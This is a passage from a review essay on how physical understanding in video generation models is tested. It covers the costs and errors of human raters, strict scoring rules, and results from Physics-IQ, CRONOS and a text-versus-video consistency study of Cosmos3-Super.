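### What human raters add and what they cost

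Tilak and colleagues used human raters to avoid the circularity. Two raters experienced with generated media watched each clip several times and answered narrow questions, such as whether a flame travels towards the match head. They worked separately, then settled their disagreements together. The test still relied partly on a model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, though people removed the irrelevant and unclear ones.

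This choice kept the benchmark to 100 prompts, and every new generator requires another round of 1,364 questions. Tilak and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources.

Human rating costs a modest amount for a larger benchmark with simpler questions. Gu and colleagues paid raters $18 an hour and had three of them judge each clip. If each judgement takes 30 seconds, rating 1,050 clips from a new generator takes about 26 hours of work and costs about $470. A research group can afford that for a published comparison, but a developer who wants to test a model every day during training will need an automatic judge.

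Human raters also make systematic errors. *PhyProbe* cites research in which observers reliably noticed only obvious violations. It adds that overall picture quality influences raters, and that their standards shift as generators improve, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Mixing in simulated clips with known faults would show how many violations the raters miss. Reusing the same clips every year would show whether their standards had shifted.

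### All-or-nothing scoring

Under strict scoring, a clip passes only if it satisfies every item in the rubric. Cui and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a clip with one physical error is physically wrong, however good the rest looks. Seedance 2.0 passed on the physics of the picture in 84.0% of ordinary clips, on the physics of the sound in 76.9% and on the match between them in 75.0%. It passed on all three in only 66.0%.

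The effect grows with the number of items. If a generator satisfies each item 90% of the time and the items are independent, it passes a rubric of *n* items with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three items and 43% for eight. In practice the loss is smaller, because failures tend to occur together. Seedance would have scored 48% if its failures were independent. Longer rubrics will still lower a benchmark's scores, so ordinary and impossible prompts can be compared fairly only if their rubrics are about equally long.

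Strict scoring also compounds raters' mistakes. If a single rater wrongly marks 5% of satisfied items as failed, a perfect clip passes all eight items only 66% of the time. With a majority vote among three independent raters, the error per item falls to 0.7%, and the perfect clip passes 94% of the time.

Partial credit has the opposite fault, because it gives a clip credit just for showing the right snail in the right garden. Reporting both scores is safest. When Cui and colleagues scored clips by the share of physics items each clip satisfied, the top five generators stayed in the same order.

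### A checklist for a sound test

| Check | Confound it addresses |
|---|---|
| Make both clips of a pair with the same renderer or generator, and put both through the same editing | Rendering artefacts and the look of generated video |
| Show each movement in one setting where it is possible and one where it isn't | Visual differences between possible and impossible clips |
| Give credit only when a model gets both clips of a pair right | The habit of saying yes |
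| Repeat the test without the video, with one frame and with shuffled frames | Questions that need no video or no motion |
| Keep the answers secret and render new scenes for each round | Test items seen in training |
| Compare a model judge with people separately on ordinary and impossible prompts, and with a judge that fails everything | Priors that the judge shares with the generator |
| Measure times and positions with a program wherever the rubric allows | Judges that report what usually happens |
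| Include clips with known faults, and reuse some of them every year | Raters who miss subtle faults or change their standards |
| Report each item's pass rate beside the strict score, and keep rubrics equally long | Scores that fall because the rubric is long |

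## Whether a model's physics generalises and agrees across its outputs

A ball that rolls off a table falls the same way whether the camera is on its left or right, so a system that uses a world model should predict the same fall from both angles. It should also handle new combinations of familiar objects, and it should give the same answer in words as in pictures if both draw on one representation of the scene. A system that relies on surface heuristics can fail in any of these cases.

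These tests mostly use possible events, so researchers can film or simulate the correct outcome. They also help explain failures on impossible requests, because a generator that can't apply ordinary gravity from a new camera angle would probably fail to reverse gravity too, however strong or weak its prior towards ordinary physics.

### Generators trained from scratch

Outsiders don't know which clips a commercial generator was trained on, so they can't tell whether a test goes beyond them. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, a study that framed much of the later debate, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own generators on simulated two-dimensional videos. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling under gravity while moving sideways. Each generator received the first three frames, which are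 enough to work out the speed, and had to produce the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

The generators were almost perfect within the range of speeds and sizes used in training. For motion at constant speed, the largest network trained on the most data had an average speed error of 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that the measuring program gives on correct clips. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Enlarging the networks and increasing the training data from 30,000 to 3 million videos steadily reduced errors within the range but not outside it.

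Kang and colleagues trained one generator on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), with nothing in between. When the opening frames showed a medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed from the training set. With a narrower gap, the generator mostly got the missing speeds right. In another experiment, the training clips showed only fast balls, and half of them were mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. A slow ball that started out moving right sometimes reversed. The researchers conclude from these errors that the generator was imitating the nearest training case.

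They also tested which features determine whether a training case counts as near. One generator learned from clips of red balls and blue squares, then had to continue clips of blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the blue ball turned into a square or the red square into a ball, so colour took precedence over shape. In similar comparisons, colour had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape.

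These failures are strong evidence that these networks, at least, relied on a surface heuristic. The object kept its shape and speed in every training clip, so a generator that had learned those two rules would have passed both tests. This one had instead learned to associate blue with square shapes.

The generator did much better with new combinations of objects. In a richer simulated world, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks. The researchers held back ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test clips physically abnormal when the generator had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30 and 10% when it had trained on 60. For combinations in the training set, the share stayed at 2% to 3%. More varied training data therefore helped the generator reuse what it had learned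 about single objects and their interactions, but it didn't help with speeds outside the range.

Later studies moved to large generators trained on internet video, which is far more varied than scenes of red balls and blue squares. Researchers test these models by filming unusual events or changing features that shouldn't affect the physics.

### Physics-IQ

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments for their benchmark, Physics-IQ, including a kettlebell dropped on a pillow and dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator receives the last frame of a video's three-second opening, or several frames if it accepts them, and continues the scene for five seconds. Most generators also receive a description that doesn't reveal the outcome.

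Three of the four measures compare where movement occurs in the real and generated clips. The simplest is

overlap = area with movement in both clips / area with movement in either clip

The second metric also checks when each area moves, and the third checks how much it moves. The fourth measures the difference between the pixels. The combined score is scaled so that a second take of the same experiment would score 100.

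Physics scores for eight versions of 2024 models ranged from 10.0 for Sora to 29.5 for a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames. To measure visual realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated clip and asked which was generated. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and between 74.8% and 86.9% of the time for the others. The correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which was not significant (*p* = 0.249).

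Eight data points are too few to establish the researchers' conclusion that physical understanding is unrelated to visual realism. The negative correlation also depends on Sora, since the published scores give a correlation of about +0.2 without it. Sora lost points partly for cutting to new camera shots, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than an error about physics. Individual clips are better evidence for the conclusion. For example, given a scene in which a burning match is lowered into water, Runway's Gen-3 produced a photorealistic clip in which a candle appeared from nowhere and lit.

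Motamed and colleagues give further arguments for each side of the dispute over whether models can learn physics from video. Proponents point out that language models learned syntax just by predicting the next word, and that the brain also seems to predict what it is about to see. Sceptics reply that a model trained on clips learns only from a digital world, while a robot or an animal acts in the real one. The results give some support to both sides. VideoPoet correctly showed a brush smearing paint on glass, and the generators tended to handle fluids better than solid mechanics, according to the project page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*. But the same generators often showed solid objects passing through each other.

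### What an audit changed

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself in *Physics-IQ Verified*. Two of the benchmark's original researchers were on the team. Of the 198 test items, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement that wasn't part of the experiment. One prompt described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, although the platform stood still. The team corrected the prompts, adapted them to each generator and removed the stray movement from the scoring.

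On the corrected version, six newer generators scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video). The scale also changed, so these scores don't show how much generators have improved since 2024. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third in the ranking, partly because the stray movement had inflated its score more than the others'.

Sora 2 shows how much a score can depend on things other than physics. On the corrected scale, it scored 15.7 with the original prompts and 26.5 with the improved ones, largely because the camera moved less. The service also changed over time. On the original scale and with the original prompts, a single run in October 2025 scored 42.8, but runs in April 2026 averaged 12.7. The pixel error rose more than eightfold between those dates, possibly because the camera had started to move, so Sora 2 didn't necessarily get worse at physics.

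By June 2026, the best score on the original version was 62.6, more than twice the best from 2024. It came from a method that uses V-JEPA 2 to improve the physics during generation, so the score is only partly due to the generator.

Physics-IQ still has a weakness that better prompts can't remove. It compares each clip with one recording, so a generator loses points when it shows a different outcome that is equally possible. For example, nobody can tell exactly how fast a ball is rolling from a single frame.

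### The same event from another angle

Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, allow for this by simulating three versions of every scene, with a low, medium or high value for one property such as friction. They compare the motion in the generated clip with whichever version is closest to it. Each scene is photorealistic and shows one of three events: an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind something and comes out again.

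The researchers change one feature of a scene at a time: the viewpoint, the surroundings, the type of object or its appearance. They then check how much the quality of the generated clip changes:

sensitivity = quality difference between versions of the scene / typical quality difference between seeds

The sensitivity score is an average over five measures of quality: motion, physical plausibility, and the stability of the background, the object's appearance and the object's shape. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the scene affects quality about as much as regenerating the clip with another seed. The table shows results for five open generators on falling objects, starting from a single frame. A clip is successful if it passes a threshold on every measure.

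| Generator | Successful clips | Appearance | Object type | Surroundings | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 40% | 0.48 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Wan 2.2 | 24% | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 19% | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 9% | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| MAGI-1 | 2% | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

Appearance, which includes colour, mattered least for every generator, whereas colour had overridden everything else in the small networks of Kang and colleagues. Those networks learned from clips in which colour always predicted shape, but internet video contains toy trucks and bottles in many colours. More varied training therefore seems to have removed the colour heuristic, but not the dependence on viewpoint.

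Begiristain and colleagues infer that the generators rely on visual patterns that don't transfer between viewpoints. That may be right, but sensitivity reflects changes in quality measures, only some of which concern physics. A new angle can make the object look smaller or reveal more background, which could change the stability scores even if the object falls correctly. Scoring the simulator's own clips from each angle would show how much of the effect comes from the measures.

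The prompts for falling objects also conflict with the scoring. They say that the object "vertically descends" after reaching the edge, but a rolling object keeps its forward speed and falls in an arc, and the VLM that judges plausibility checks whether the path is an arc. A generator that followed the prompt literally could therefore lose marks, and a single wrong answer halves the plausibility score. Most of the generators scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on falls, so this conflict could explain much of their loss. It can't explain all the differences between models, because Cosmos3-Super scored 0.88 with the same prompts.

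The larger model did not do better in the one comparison available. Given five opening frames, Cosmos2.5 succeeded in 23% of clips with 2 billion parameters and 14% with 14 billion. The researchers connect this to the earlier finding that larger networks don't extrapolate better. But the larger version lost most of its points on background stability. Its physical plausibility was similar (0.67 against 0.71 for the smaller version), and people rated its motion slightly higher.

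The researchers also filmed similar events with real objects. MiniMax-H3's success rate was 36% on simulated scenes and 16% on real ones, and its plausibility fell from 0.91 to 0.58. The researchers describe the gap between simulated and real footage as small, but these drops seem too large for that. The size of the gap is uncertain because the real test had only 45 clips per generator and the scenes weren't exact copies. *Apple-π* (2026), another benchmark for video models, reports a persistent gap between simulation and reality.

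### Right in words and wrong on screen

Some recent models produce both text and video, so researchers can ask one model for the same prediction in both forms. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this with NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super in *One Model, Two Physical Stories*. They described a simple experiment, including its physical values, and asked for the outcome in words. Then they gave the video generator the same values and an opening frame, without stating the outcome.

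The text answers were right on all 22 questions. The videos, with eight seeds for each of 20 settings, were mostly wrong:

| Experiment | What decides the outcome | What the videos showed | Correct clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball dropped on a block | Rebound height is *e*²*h*, for bounciness *e* and drop height *h* | Few valid bounces, many distorted clips | 1 of 24 |
| Cube on a 25° ramp | It slides if the friction coefficient is below tan 25°, about 0.47 | The cube never moved | 0 of 24 where it should slide, 24 of 24 where it should stay |
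| Cube pushed along a table | It stops after *v*² / (2*μg*), for speed *v* and friction *μ* | About the same distance at every speed | 2 of 40 |
| Pendulum | The rod's length and the release angle set the width of the swing | No swing, or one that was too wide | 0 of 32 |

The videos of a cube on a ramp are all correct when the cube should stay still, but only because it stays still in every case. A pushed cube should slide nine times as far when its speed triples from 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second, but in the videos it slid about ten cube-widths at every speed. Only clips at the highest speed were correct, because ten widths was close enough to the right distance there.

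The researchers then tested whether stating the outcome in the prompt would close the gap. They added the event ("the cube slides"), then how far the object moves, then its position at particular times. On the low-friction ramp, the cube slid in 0, 3 and 6 of 8 clips respectively. For the bouncing ball, more detail often made the clip worse, with objects vanishing or drifting. False statements also affected the output. When the prompt said that the pendulum "remains hanging", it swung in 3 of 8 clips, compared with 6 or 7 when the prompt was correct or neutral.

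The wording could therefore affect whether something moved, but it had little effect on how far. A prompt for a pendulum swing four bob-widths wide produced a median width of seven. Changing the guidance scale didn't correct this. Only one seed produced a swing at all three settings (3, 6 and 9), and the swing was too wide each time.

The study was meant to compare two kinds of help, the model's own prediction and the correct one. The model's text predictions were nearly always correct, so the two were mostly the same, and the experiment can't show whether a generator follows its own predictions more readily than predictions from another source.

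These results are good evidence that the video output doesn't use the physics in the text output, but weaker evidence that the text output relies on a world model. The prompt supplied values such as the friction coefficient, so the model could have produced its text answers by putting those values into a textbook formula, without representing the scene.

Cosmos3-Super is also only loosely a single model. Text and video each have about 31 billion separate parameters and share only 1.6 billion. The video part has access to the text part's internal representation of the prompt, but it may not have learned to use a number represented there. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested only this model family, and the text and video outputs of a model with another design might agree more often.

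### Practice on towers of blocks

If watching isn't enough, as the sceptics argue, a model might learn more general physics by acting. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, using Qwen3-VL-8B and simulated towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the model judged whether a tower would stand. In the others, it gave one or two numbers for how far to move a misplaced block.

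One group of models learned by trial and error, receiving a higher reward the better the tower. The other learned from examples of the best answer. Both groups became nearly perfect at the task they trained on, but what they learned seldom carried over to the others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and error | Examples | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | The same task | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |
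| Centring the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Centring the top block | Judging stability | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Centring the top block | Centring a block on the floor | −0.15 | −0.26 | 20 |
| Moving a floor block sideways and up | Moving it sideways only | 5.4 | 19.3 | 20 |

The fourth row is the most revealing because centring a block on the floor is the same task as centring the top block, only with larger distances. The model failed at it, but should have succeeded if it had learned how distance in the picture relates to its answer. The small video generators failed similarly at speeds outside their training range. The score of 5.4 in the last row understates what the model learned, since it often gave two numbers where the task required one. It scored 12.8 when only valid answers were counted.

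Some results suggest shared knowledge. Training on the top block improved judgements of stability, which depend on the same offset. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also learned the stability task faster after the same training. Probes could read both the offset and the stability from the model's activations, even before any training. But a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to tell whether a tower is stable, so the probes don't show that the model represents balance.

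On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model scored below the human average.

Trial and error gave no reliable advantage, which counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument. But the model's interaction with the tower was limited. It made one move and received only a number, whereas a child who knocks over a tower can watch it fall and try again. In a further version, the model saw the results of two earlier moves, but someone else had chosen those moves.

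### Partial knowledge and the human standard

Defenders of the world-model reading can accept most of these results and reply that knowledge of physics is often partial and local. Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light, but engineers who use it still know some physics. Similarly, a generator that is right about speeds only within a certain range, or about paint but not tangerines, may have a world model that covers only part of the world.

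People's intuitive physics is also unreliable. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball goes straight. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1986 that students did better when water came out of a curved hose, but solving that problem didn't help them with the ball. Kaiser had earlier found that people were better at recognising the correct path in an animation than in a drawing. So people, too, fail to transfer a rule between similar problems and give different answers in different formats. People also commonly expect an object dropped by someone walking to fall straight down, which is much how the *CRONOS* prompts describe a fall.

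This weakens any argument that a single inconsistency rules out a world model, since it would apply equally to people. It also makes some benchmarks look too strict. Physics-IQ gives a score of 100 only if a model's video matches a real recording as closely as a second take of the same event does, and a person asked to draw the next five seconds would probably score well below that. In *QuantiPhy*, people who estimated speeds and sizes by eye did only slightly better than ChatGPT-5.1.

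But people may not use a world model for every problem either. They could use a heuristic for the drawing of the tube and something closer to simulation to catch a ball. If so, the human errors show that one mind can use both methods, and researchers still have to judge a model's errors case by case.

A model with local knowledge should at least respond correctly to changes within some range. The small generators of Kang and colleagues did so, because inside the training range the balls they generated kept the speed shown in the opening frames. The generators also handled most new combinations of familiar objects. It's reasonable to say they had learned something about motion, though not a general law.

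Cosmos3-Super didn't meet the condition for pushed cubes, since the distance hardly changed across the five speeds. However, the prompt gave the speed only as a number, because a single opening frame can't show motion. The generator might do better if it could see the cube moving. In *CRONOS*, most scores, including Cosmos3-Super's for motion, improved when generators that accept several frames received five instead of one. The failure may therefore lie in connecting numbers to movement, as with the stated gravity values in *PhysResponse*.

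Comparing models with people helps least when objects change shape or vanish. Students who draw a curved path for the ball get its direction wrong, but they still expect it to remain a ball. When a model turns the blue ball into a square, it breaks one of the principles that developmental psychologists look for in infants, even though the scene contains nothing else to track. A model with partial knowledge of motion could make that error, but not if it represented the ball as a lasting object.
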